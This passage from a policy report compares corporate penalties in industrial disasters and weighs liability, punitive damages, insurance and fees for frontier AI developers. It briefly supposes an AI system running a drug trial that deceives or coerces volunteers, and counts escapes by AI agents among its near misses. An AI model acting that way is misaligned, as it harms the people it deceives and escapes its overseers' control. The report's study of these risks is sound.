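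| Deepwater Horizon | 11 deaths, over 3 million barrels of oil | $6.8 billion | About $65 billion | Still operating |
| Lac-Mégantic | 47 deaths, town centre destroyed | CA$1 million | About CA$450 million, nearly all from other companies | Bankrupt within five weeks |
| Camp Fire | 85 deaths, over 18,000 buildings | $3.4 million | $25.5 billion, including earlier fires | Bankrupt in 2019, recovered in 2020, still operating |
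| 737 MAX | 346 deaths | $487 million | About $20 billion, plus confidential settlements | Still operating |

Fines were a small part of the bill in every case. BP's share was the highest, at about 10 percent.

### BP could pay

BP's total costs from the Gulf oil spill had reached around $65 billion by January 2018, according to Bousso's *BP Deepwater Horizon costs balloon to $65 billion*. The largest part was a $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government, five states and hundreds of local governments. The Justice Department's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* lists a $5.5 billion civil penalty, $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources and up to $5.9 billion for the economic losses of states and local governments. BP had already pleaded guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter and other crimes. Insurance Journal's *BP to Pay $4.5 Billion to U.S. for Gulf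 Oil Spill* (2012) put the criminal fine at $1.256 billion, then the largest in American history.

The civil penalty was so large because the Clean Water Act bases the maximum fine on the number of barrels spilled, at $4,300 a barrel for gross negligence. The judge found that BP had been grossly negligent and that about 3.2 million barrels had reached the Gulf, so the maximum was $13.7 billion. None of the AI laws compared earlier has a multiplier like this.

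BP probably came closer than any of the others to paying for all the harm it did. Bishop and colleagues (2017) surveyed American households and estimated that they would have paid $17.2 billion to prevent the damage to nature. That figure excludes lost fishing and tourism income. Another federal law would have limited BP's liability for such economic losses to $75 million, but BP promised not to use the limit. If BP had refused, the government would first have had to prove gross negligence, and the victims would have waited years for the outcome.

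BP survived because it was very large and had time to pay. It took in nearly $300 billion in 2010, sold oil fields and other assets to raise cash, and has been paying in instalments since. The payments for damage to natural resources alone total $8.8 billion over 15 years, according to the Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council. BP made $1.2 billion of settlement payments in 2025, 15 years after the spill, according to MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

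### MMA could not, and Union Carbide did not have to

MMA had CA$25 million of liability insurance. At the American value of a statistical life, that would cover fewer than two of the 47 deaths at Lac-Mégantic. The railway filed for bankruptcy a month after the explosion, and its remaining assets sold for less than the amount of its insurance.

Most of the money that victims and the Quebec government received came from about 25 other companies with some connection to the train, including the oil's suppliers and the firms that leased out the tank cars. They paid into a fund in exchange for protection from lawsuits. Canadian Pacific, which had hauled the oil earlier in its journey, refused to contribute, and a Quebec judge cleared it of liability in 2022. A court fined MMA CA$1 million for polluting the local waters, after the company had stopped running trains.

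The explosion killed slightly fewer people than the threshold event, so a company can be unable to pay what a court orders for a disaster at the bottom of the catastrophic range. A startup with a capable model could be in the same position as MMA.

Union Carbide was in no danger of going bankrupt. India's government sued it for $3.3 billion over the Bhopal gas leak and accepted $470 million in 1989, about 5 percent of the company's yearly sales. Its shares rose when the settlement was announced. Before interest, the settlement came to less than $1,000 for each person officially counted as injured, even if none of it went to the families of the dead. At the American value per life, the officially counted deaths alone would come to $75 billion, and campaigners believe several times as many people died.

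One reason for the low figure is that an American judge had sent the victims' case to India, where courts awarded much smaller damages and had little experience of mass lawsuits. Union Carbide also denied responsibility for its Indian subsidiary's actions and blamed the leak on sabotage by a worker. In 2010, India's government tried to reopen the settlement to get more than $1 billion extra, but the country's supreme court refused in 2023. The criminal case against the subsidiary ended in 2010 with a fine of 500,000 rupees, or about $11,000, and Union Carbide itself never appeared in the Indian criminal court.

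### Small fines and large bills at PG&E and Boeing

PG&E's criminal fine was small because California law allowed only $10,000 per count of manslaughter, before surcharges. The state's utility regulator then announced a $2.1 billion penalty. Nearly all of it consisted of costs that PG&E could not pass on to customers. The only part payable in cash was a $200 million fine, which the regulator permanently suspended.

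PG&E's civil settlements came to $25.5 billion, about 7,500 times the criminal fine. They covered the Camp Fire and several earlier fires, and PG&E could agree to them only in bankruptcy. Insurers and the investment funds that had bought their claims got $11 billion, local governments got $1 billion, and a trust for individual victims got $13.5 billion. Half of the trust's money was in PG&E shares, so the victims' compensation depended partly on how well the company did. The trust has been able to pay only about 70 percent of each approved claim. PG&E stayed in business partly because northern California had no other electricity network.

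Prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving aviation regulators about a flight-control system. In January 2021 the company signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept its promises. According to Fortune (2021), the deal was worth $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and other customers and $500 million for the crash victims' families. The fine was $243.6 million.

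Federal law would have allowed a fine of twice Boeing's gain or twice other people's financial loss. The Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) used the gain, $243.6 million, which made the maximum $487.2 million, or $1.4 million per death. If prosecutors had used the airlines' loss and proved that the fraud caused it, the maximum would have been at least $3.5 billion. Polinsky and Shavell's warning about fines based on gain applies here, because Boeing's gain was mostly what it saved on pilot training and had almost nothing to do with the harm.

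Two days before the three-year agreement ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The families' lawyer wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the accident exposed Boeing's failure to keep its safety promises. In May 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. A judge rejected the plea deal that followed. In the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing agreed to pay the other half of the maximum fine and a further $444.5 million to the families, and to spend $455 million on compliance and safety. In return, the government dropped the case.

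Judge Reed O'Connor approved the dismissal in November 2025 because he thought he had no power to stop it, but he complained that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit held that the law on victims' rights did not let it review the merits of a dismissal (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026, and its judgment took effect on June 18, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing was not convicted, although it admitted the facts.

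Juries have valued the deaths much more highly than prosecutors did. Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so jurors only had to set the damages. They awarded one family $28.45 million in November 2025 and another $49.5 million in May 2026 (Yamat, 2026, *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died in Boeing*). The second award included $21 million for what the passenger went through before the plane hit the ground. Naoise Connolly Ryan, for whom the failed appeal is named, then won $29 million for the death of her husband (News Central TV, *Chicago Jury Awards $29 Million for Boeing Crash*). If Boeing had paid each of the 346 families the lowest of these amounts, the total would have been $9.8 billion. It settled most of the claims confidentially, so the amount it actually paid is not public.

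Boeing's biggest expense came from regulators' grounding of the plane, which lasted 20 months in the United States. In January 2020 the company estimated that the crisis would cost it $18.6 billion, mainly in compensation to airlines and higher production costs (Los Angeles Times' *Boeing posts first annual loss since 1997* (2020)). That is 38 times the fine, and CBS News noted that the estimate left out lawsuits by the families.

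### Repeat offenders

Three of these companies had recently been penalized for other failures. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and BP paid a $50 million criminal fine, which was less than it made in sales every two hours. PG&E was on probation during the Camp Fire because one of its gas pipelines had exploded in 2010 and killed eight people. When the probation ended in 2022, the judge called the company "a continuing menace to California." Boeing broke its agreement with prosecutors within three years of signing it.

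These three cases don't prove that penalties fail to change companies. Nobody knows how many more accidents the three companies would have had without being penalized, and a list of famous disasters leaves out every company that behaved well because it feared a penalty. To measure deterrence, researchers have to compare similar companies facing different threats of punishment.

### What happens when the threat of paying changes

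*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares parent companies that a 1998 US Supreme Court decision affected differently. Before the decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, some federal courts readily made parents pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution, while others did so only in narrow circumstances. The Supreme Court imposed a narrow rule everywhere, which gave parents more protection in regions where courts had readily made them pay and changed little for parents elsewhere.

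Toxic emissions from the subsidiaries whose parents gained protection then rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others, although output had not grown. The plants seem to have polluted more because their owners invested less in pollution control equipment, and the effect was stronger where a subsidiary was closer to insolvency. Both findings fit the theory of judgment-proof companies. They also suggest that a developer that moved dangerous work into a thinly funded subsidiary would spend less on safety, though the rise in emissions was modest.

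Texas made the opposite change with a 2001 law that required oil and gas producers to buy cover for damage they could not pay for themselves. Boomhower (2019) studied the law in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. According to the American Economic Association, which published the study, insurers based premiums on each company's finances and safety record. Producers had to comply when they next renewed their yearly licences, so Boomhower could compare companies that already needed cover with similar ones that did not yet.

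After the rule took effect, small producers cut their output and did much less environmental damage. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. In an earlier working paper, Boomhower estimated that about 6 percent of producers left the industry immediately, and that output fell by about 4 percent among the smallest 80 percent of those that stayed. The companies that left tended to be small and to have poor environmental records. The rule therefore worked partly by making companies more careful and partly by driving some of the worst ones out of the industry.

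The size of the response is surprising because the required sums were modest. They were also far too small to pay for the harm. An analysis by ProPublica and Capital & Main, in Talking Points Memo's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*, found that the money set aside in 15 oil-producing states would cover less than 2 percent of the projected cost of plugging and cleaning up wells. A requirement to set money aside can evidently improve conduct even if taxpayers still have to pay for nearly all of the cleanup.

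Neither study shows what managers were thinking. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2017) offers rare evidence of this, from internal documents that lawsuits forced the chemical company DuPont to hand over. For decades, a DuPont plant in West Virginia released C8, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, into the air and the Ohio River. The documents show that managers knew of the danger by 1984, discussed how to reduce the emissions and decided not to.

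DuPont eventually paid around $1 billion for its pollution, but Shapira and Zingales conclude that polluting was the profitable choice when the managers made it, given reasonable assumptions about their chance of getting caught. Much of the reason is that the payments came so late. The largest settlement, of $671 million, came in 2017. At a discount rate of 8 percent, $1 billion due in 2017 was worth only $79 million in 1984. A manager who saw a one-in-five chance of having to pay it would have spent no more than about $16 million to avoid it.

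DuPont is only one company, and researchers know about its conduct only because it was caught, but the case is useful evidence of how liability fails. DuPont controlled nearly all the information about the chemical C8, so regulators, neighbours and customers could not react for years. In 2005 it agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle charges that it had withheld what it knew from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The settlement was then a record for that kind of case, but it equalled only about five hours of DuPont's sales. The AI laws that fine developers for staying silent have the same weakness, because their penalties are also small relative to a large company's sales.

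### When fines do work

There is good evidence that fines can reduce ordinary violations. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the improvement came from mills deciding that the regulator had become tougher, and mills that weren't fined responded about as strongly as the one that was.

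Reviews of many studies are more mixed. Gray and Shimshack (2011) surveyed research on environmental enforcement and concluded that inspections and penalties substantially reduce violations, both at the plants inspected or penalized and at others. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled studies of corporate crime more generally and found that new laws and punitive sanctions had little consistent effect by themselves. Regular inspections worked better, and a mixture of measures worked best.

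The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. Environmental agencies usually combine fines with frequent inspections, so Gray and Shimshack were largely reviewing the kind of mixture that the other team found most effective. Both reviews support spending money on detection as well as raising the maximum fine. In the earlier formula, a large fine f deters little when the probability p is close to zero, even if p times f equals the right amount.

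Almost none of this research covers catastrophes. A paper mill's managers report its discharges every month and can see what happens to other mills that exceed the limit. AI company managers deciding whether to run a test for biological weapons risk have not seen anyone punished for causing a pandemic. They could see companies punished for smaller breaches, such as skipped tests, late incident reports and violations of safety frameworks, if a regulator regularly detected these breaches and issued fines.

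### Whether reputation does the work instead

A company might behave well even without large fines if a scandal would drive away enough business. Researchers measure this loss by taking the fall in the total value of the company's shares when the misconduct becomes public and subtracting fines, damages and other direct costs. They attribute the rest to lost reputation, meaning that investors expect customers, suppliers and lenders to offer the company worse terms from then on.

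Fraud leads to very large reputational losses. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 American companies that regulators pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and reputational losses were about 7.5 times as large.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found a different result for pollution. The share prices of companies accused of breaking environmental laws between 1980 and 2000 also fell, but only by about as much as the legal penalties and clean-up would cost, which left little or nothing to attribute to reputation. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) found a similar pattern in Britain. Companies punished for mistreating customers or investors lost almost nine times the fine in market value, while those punished for harming anyone else had no measurable loss beyond the fine.

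The usual explanation is that people punish a company that might cheat them. An investor who has read a company's false accounts stops trusting its later ones, but a driver in Ohio has no selfish reason to avoid buying petrol from a company that polluted a beach in Florida. The Boeing case fits this explanation, because the victims were passengers on its customers' planes, which gave the airlines a strong reason to care.

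Publicity may affect other companies more than the company it names. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied the American workplace safety agency's policy of issuing a press release for each fine above a certain amount. Nearby workplaces in the same industry then broke far fewer rules. Johnson calculated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections would have. A regulator of frontier developers could adopt the same policy at almost no cost, although there are so few developers that most already hear about one another's failures.

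If a terrorist used a model to start an epidemic, most of the victims would be strangers to the developer. On this evidence, customers who found the model useful might well keep paying for it. The studies cover much smaller harms, though, and a company blamed for thousands of deaths would very likely lose some staff, investors or government contracts. The damage to its reputation would probably be greater if it had also lied about its safeguards, because it would have deceived its own customers.

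### What carries over to AI

None of the five companies paid as much as the $100 billion harm of the large disaster. BP came closest, paying $65 billion, which is less than 1 percent of the harm from the pandemic-scale event. BP also had about six times the yearly revenue of the example developer, and it owned oil fields that other companies wanted to buy. A developer would have fewer such assets, and its staff could leave within weeks. A 15-year instalment plan would be risky because the developer's product might be obsolete within two years.

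Bhopal is the closest match to the large disaster in deaths, and it produced by far the lowest payment relative to the harm. The reasons were mostly legal. The victims lived in a poor country, the parent company was in a rich one, and a subsidiary ran the plant. The same problems could arise with AI, because victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic could live in dozens of countries, few of which would have any power over an American developer.

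Proving the cause would usually be harder as well. Everyone knew whose well was leaking in the Gulf and whose planes had crashed, and there was no attacker to blame in either case. The C8 case may be a better guide to AI. Under a settlement with residents, DuPont paid for three independent scientists to find out whether the chemical had made people ill. They studied about 69,000 people and concluded in 2012, after seven years, that it probably caused six diseases. DuPont had agreed in advance not to dispute that finding, but it settled most of the claims only after five more years and several trials. Victims of an AI-enabled attack could face a similar wait while they tried to prove what the model had contributed, unless the developer had kept the chat logs and a court could get them.

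AI cases may also involve many companies, as Lac-Mégantic did. The fund there worked because many solvent companies feared lawsuits enough to contribute. Relying on such contributions is risky, as Canadian Pacific's refusal shows, because a company that expects to win in court has little reason to pay.

The grounding of the 737 MAX may be the most promising precedent, because it began within days of the second crash and did not require proof of fault or an estimate of the harm. If regulators made the example developer withdraw, for 20 months, a model that brings in half its revenue, the developer would lose about $42 billion in sales, 28 times the maximum European fine. That threat might well deter a developer that is not deterred by fines. But regulators grounded the plane only after 346 people had died, four months after the first crash had given them a reason to act. Withdrawing a model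 would also not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

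## Making developers pay for risks larger than their assets

If a court makes the example developer pay only after a $10 trillion pandemic, it can collect at most $500 billion, a twentieth of the harm. A legislature could get around this limit by charging the developer for the risk before a catastrophe happens, in amounts it can pay. It could also make someone with more money pay, such as an insurer, the developer's rivals or the state. Most proposals start by making it easier to hold a developer liable at all.

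### Strict liability

American courts already apply strict liability to activities they regard as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. A passer-by hit by flying rubble doesn't have to show that the blaster was careless. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat the development of frontier AI the same way.

The main advantage of strict liability is that it covers decisions that negligence law mostly ignores. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy car or should have made the trip. In an AI case, a court would consider whether the developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model. Victims could also sue over a defective product, but Weil told Filan that they would usually have to identify a reasonable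 alternative design that would have prevented the injury. That is hard when nobody knows how to build a reliably safe model.

Negligence gives developers a stronger incentive than strict liability when courts know what reasonable care is, as in the earlier example of a precaution that halves a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a pandemic-scale event. But courts usually won't know whether a developer should have delayed a release by six months, and strict liability doesn't require them to decide that.

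Judges could adopt strict liability for AI without new legislation. Weil considers this a modest step but doubts that they will take it unprompted. In almost every American state, nobody can sue for the value of a life to the person who lost it, and legislatures would have to change that. Relatives can sue only for their own losses and for what the victim suffered before dying. Weil points out that a quick and painless human extinction would therefore produce no damages. This limit's effect on smaller disasters is less clear, since the Boeing juries awarded at least $28 million per death, about twice the value of a statistical life.

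### A strict bill and a liability shield

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that any state could adopt. It would declare the training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. If the harm passed the bill's threshold, victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and the developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own.

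Under the bill, if several frontier developers contributed to a model, for instance because one trained it and another modified it, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and that developer could then recover the others' shares. A parent company would count as a developer if it managed the AI work day to day, which would make it harder to avoid liability by placing dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. Developers that let the public download a model would be liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years. The bill exempts ordinary users, cloud hosts, universities and unaffiliated companies that build products on the model. It also voids contracts that shift a developer's liability onto such companies, a practice the Future of Life Institute considers common.

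The bill applies only above set thresholds, so if a model killed 99 people without passing any of the other thresholds, their families would have to rely on existing law. The bill also doesn't require insurance or charge developers for near misses, so it would do little about harm that exceeds their assets. An attorney general could seek fines of up to $5 million per violation, or unlimited fines if the harm included significant disruption of critical infrastructure. This could produce odd results, since a cyberattack on a power grid would remove the limit but a virus that killed a few hundred people might not.

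The Illinois bill SB 3444 would have done the opposite by shielding careless developers from liability. A developer could have met the bill's safety and transparency conditions by publishing its own documents, agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The shield would have removed most of the financial reason to take the precaution above.

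OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April 2026 but disavowed the shield in written testimony to the Illinois senate in May. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, said the company had supported the bill because it could help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the shield for an endorsement (Miller (2026), in *It’s just a bill*). The senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, without a vote. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the transparency and audit bill that became law.

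### Charging for the catastrophe that nearly happened

Even under strict liability, harm above $500 billion costs the example developer nothing extra. Weil proposes closing this gap with punitive damages after near misses. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover only their injuries, so punitive damages would be added to charge the developer for the chance that a system that deceives people would do something far worse.

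Weil's formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages that the plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to collect damages for.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total ordinary damages expected from the same conduct.
- EP is an elasticity, which measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
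- EA is the average elasticity across all the injuries.

Suppose the example developer creates a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a pandemic-scale event. N is then about $10 billion a year, ignoring the small part the developer could pay. Suppose also that its models cause ten near misses a year, each with $50 million of ordinary damages and the same elasticity. CP / CT is then one-tenth, so each near miss adds $1 billion in punitive damages.

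The precaution that halves the risk would lower N to $5 billion and save the developer $5 billion a year. That saving equals the precaution's value to society and is 20 times its value to the developer under strict liability alone.

The elasticities shift the money towards the most revealing incidents. If five of the near misses are escapes by AI agents, each with an elasticity of 0.9, and five are minor scams, each with an elasticity of 0.1, the average elasticity is 0.5. Each escape then adds $1.8 billion and each scam $200 million, so the total is still $10 billion.

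An extra $1 billion in punitive damages would be a windfall for a plaintiff who lost $50 million. Weil (2024) suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that part of the punitive damages go to an AI safety fund.

### Can a jury estimate N?

A jury would have to quantify the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil proposes that experts first list the ways a model could cause one. For each, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would cause it. If there is a 10 percent chance that a model can guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, and a 1 percent chance that such a model would lead to a pandemic, the combined chance is 0.1 percent. Adding up the results for the listed catastrophes gives a minimum for N, because the experts will have missed some.

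The estimate should reflect what a reasonable developer would have believed when it released the model. Jurors could find this difficult, because they would already know the model had failed. Weil thinks experts can use the failure to decide which dangers to examine, but shouldn't raise their estimates because of it.

Experts' estimates of these probabilities vary widely, by a factor of 200 among the outbreak forecasters. Weil replied to Filan that juries don't need to be accurate in each case, as long as their errors don't lean in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. This argument is convincing for a developer that could pay the highest plausible award, but less so for a startup that one large award would bankrupt, because the startup couldn't pay large awards in full and would therefore expect to pay less than the average award.

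In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) raises the more practical objection that punitive damages would be a noisy signal, giving developers little information about which dangers to fix, so they may find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safety. Weil answers such doubts by arguing that regulators face a harder task, because they must know both how large the risks are and what developers should do about them. That is a good argument against detailed safety rules, but Trout's alternative, a fee, would not require them either.

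### Hidden and missing near misses

Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without removing the danger behind them. Weil acknowledged this worry to Filan, but the formula partly deals with it. If the example developer cut its near misses from ten a year to two without reducing the risk of a pandemic, each would bring $5 billion in punitive damages, and the total would still be $10 billion. The developer could avoid these damages only by eliminating or hiding every near miss.

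Developers hiding near misses may be the bigger problem. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, which California law did not require it to report. If disclosure could lead to a billion-dollar lawsuit, the next developer would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Weil's proposal would therefore need a duty to report near misses, and a penalty for failing to report that is large enough to outweigh the damages avoided.

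Some catastrophes may come without any near misses. A model might behave well until it can do great harm, or an attacker might succeed at the first attempt. The rarer near misses are, the more of the catastrophe's cost a developer must pay for each one, as the table shows for the pandemic-scale event.

| Near misses for every catastrophe | Punitive damages for each | Could the example developer pay? |
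|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1 billion | Yes, with about a week's revenue |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | Yes, with about ten weeks' revenue |
| 100 | $100 billion | Only if investors stayed |
| 10 | $1 trillion | No |

The earlier example belongs in the first row, because ten near misses a year and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a pandemic work out to 10,000 near misses per pandemic. Nobody knows which row is realistic. Weil concedes that if near misses are rare, legislators may need a different tool, such as requiring approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

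In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) also notes that developers could move to countries with weaker laws. Victims could still win judgments at home, but would struggle to collect if the developers had few assets there.

### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

Under American law, a plaintiff normally has to prove malice or recklessness to win punitive damages, which is harder than proving negligence. A state legislature could drop that requirement, but it could not override the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, which the Supreme Court has used to limit the size of awards.

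In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages that Utah's supreme court had allowed against an insurer for refusing to settle a claim. The ordinary damages were $1 million. The Court wrote that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would satisfy due process, and that when the ordinary damages are substantial, the limit may be an equal amount.

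In the example above, the developer pays $1 billion in punitive damages on top of $50 million in ordinary damages, a ratio of 20 to 1.

| Ratio the court allows | Punitive damages per near miss | Total for ten | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | $1 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| 9 to 1 | $450 million | $4.5 billion | 45% |
| 1 to 1 | $50 million | $500 million | 5% |

A limit of 9 to 1 weakens the developer's incentive to take the precaution more than the last column shows. If the precaution halves N, the formula gives $500 million per near miss, which is still above the $450 million limit. The developer would therefore pay $450 million per near miss with or without the precaution, and would save on punitive damages only if the precaution also reduced the number of near misses.

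In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court cut the punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million, the same amount as the compensatory damages. The Court based this 1-to-1 ratio on federal maritime law, not the Constitution, so the ratio does not bind state courts in AI cases. But the decision suggests that the Court is wary of punitive damages that are a large multiple of compensatory damages, even after a notorious disaster.

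A plaintiff could cite an earlier case, *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld punitive damages more than 500 times the ordinary damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. That reasoning resembles Weil's, but *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) weakens the argument by holding that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the potential victims of a pandemic would be outside the lawsuit. A jury could consider the danger to them when deciding how blameworthy the developer was, but probably could not add damages for each life at risk, as the formula requires.

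Weil told Filan that a statute announcing the new damages in advance might satisfy the courts, because due process is partly about fair warning. The statute would help with fair warning, but the objection about people outside the lawsuit would remain. A legislature could avoid both that objection and the ratio limit by collecting the same money as a fine, but the fine would be subject to the Excessive Fines Clause.

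Weil expects judges to reject the change to punitive damages and thinks legislation is more likely to succeed. Such a law would still be unusual, because when American legislatures change injury law, they almost always reduce liability.

### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents, combines private insurance with a shared fund. Since 2024, each large nuclear power site has had to carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

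Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident, at no more than about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. No accident has yet required these payments. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The shared fund would be harder to copy in AI because there are so few frontier developers. Five developers paying $166 million each would raise only $830 million. To match the nuclear fund, each would have to pay more than $3 billion.

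Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed adapting the nuclear model to AI. Frontier developers alone would be strictly liable for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap their liability to keep premiums affordable. Trout suggested that a cap much above $200 billion would not make developers more careful. That may have been true when few developers were worth that much, but it is doubtful for the example developer, because a $200 billion cap would reduce what the precaution is worth to that developer from $250 million a year to $100 million.

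Trout expects insurers to act as private regulators. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges safer ones lower premiums. The industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, which led to the removal of the utility's chief executive.

In a later article, Trout argues that the details of an AI mandate matter a great deal. A broad one, covering many companies and everyday accidents up to about $100 million, would achieve little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and the largest companies would buy cover from captives, which are insurers that they own themselves. Trout instead recommends a narrow mandate:

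- It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier.
- It would cover specified catastrophic risks, with limits of about $2 billion or more.
- Insurers could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons.
- Captives would not count, and insurers would need a strong financial rating.

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover, but little above $500 million. Yearly premiums might be 6 to 10 percent of the limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. To fill the gap, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the state would make insurance companies provide the cover jointly. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but, judging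 by its name, may have an interest in the idea.

At a premium of 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost the example developer $200 million a year, an affordable 0.4 percent of its revenue. But the insurer would have even less at stake in a pandemic than the developer. It could lose only $2 billion, so the precaution that halves the pandemic risk would save it an average of $1 million a year, compared with about $250 million for the developer. The insurer would therefore have little financial reason to insist on a precaution that costs $100 million, unless the precaution also prevented smaller disasters.

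The case for the insurance mandate thus depends on insurers judging risks more accurately than developers do. Weil makes the same argument about developers whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk. An insurer that took the risk seriously could refuse to cover these developers or charge them more, whatever their leaders believed. A mandate would also apply to all the leading developers, so none would fall behind the others by complying.

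### The lesson from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which draws on the record of cyber insurance. According to Trout's account of their argument, AI insurers would struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one, so they would set premiums mainly by things they could easily check, such as a company's size and the industries that use its products. A developer that spent heavily on safety might then pay as much as one that didn't. Insurers could also add so many exclusions that the cover was worth little.

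Trout accepts much of this but argues that insurers can still demand specific precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often refuse to cover companies that don't require a second proof of identity at login. Even crude premiums would make a company pay more as it expanded, which might slow a reckless race. Trout adds that government agencies would also struggle to price these risks.

Insurers have a mixed record on other catastrophes. Trout finds that they have priced the risks of nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths fairly well. But they were unprepared for the September 11 attacks and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic, because they had not seriously considered such losses. Frontier AI probably involves both kinds of risk.

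The Texas insurance rule for oil producers gives Trout some support, since it reduced pollution even though the required sums were far below the possible damage. However, Texas insurers could look at producers' past spills, whereas AI insurers would have almost no record of catastrophes. Cyber insurance is a closer comparison in that respect, so Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right that premiums would only weakly reward safety. Trout's inspections and conditions look more promising, provided the insurer has good technical staff and the developer has to let them in.

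### The state as insurer of last resort

A pandemic-scale disaster would cost far more than any private insurer could cover. Governments would probably pay for much of the damage, because they can't credibly commit to leaving the victims without help. Trout's 2024 paper on uninsurable risks therefore proposes that the state charge developers for this protection in advance.

A developer would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the run's expected harm. In the running example, a 0.1 percent chance of the pandemic-scale event would mean a fee of $10 billion, and taking the precaution would cut it to $5 billion. The developer would pay whether or not a near miss occurs, so the fee works even for catastrophes that give no warning.

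The government would set the probabilities by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. Trout would reward honesty with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert would give an estimate and predict what the others will answer, and would earn more if their estimate turned out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts who care only about the payment do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to do the same. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

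Honest experts can still be wrong, and the survey can't reveal a danger that all of them have overlooked. Weil objects to taxing risk in advance because nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it fails. If regulators could, Weil argues, they could simply decide whether to allow its release. A fee might still be useful when experts can estimate the risk but nobody is sure of the model's benefits. It would reward precautions only if the survey distinguished one developer's models from another's. Trout recommends tying the fee to computing power, adjusted for more efficient training methods. On its own, that would charge careful and careless developers the same amount for equally large models.

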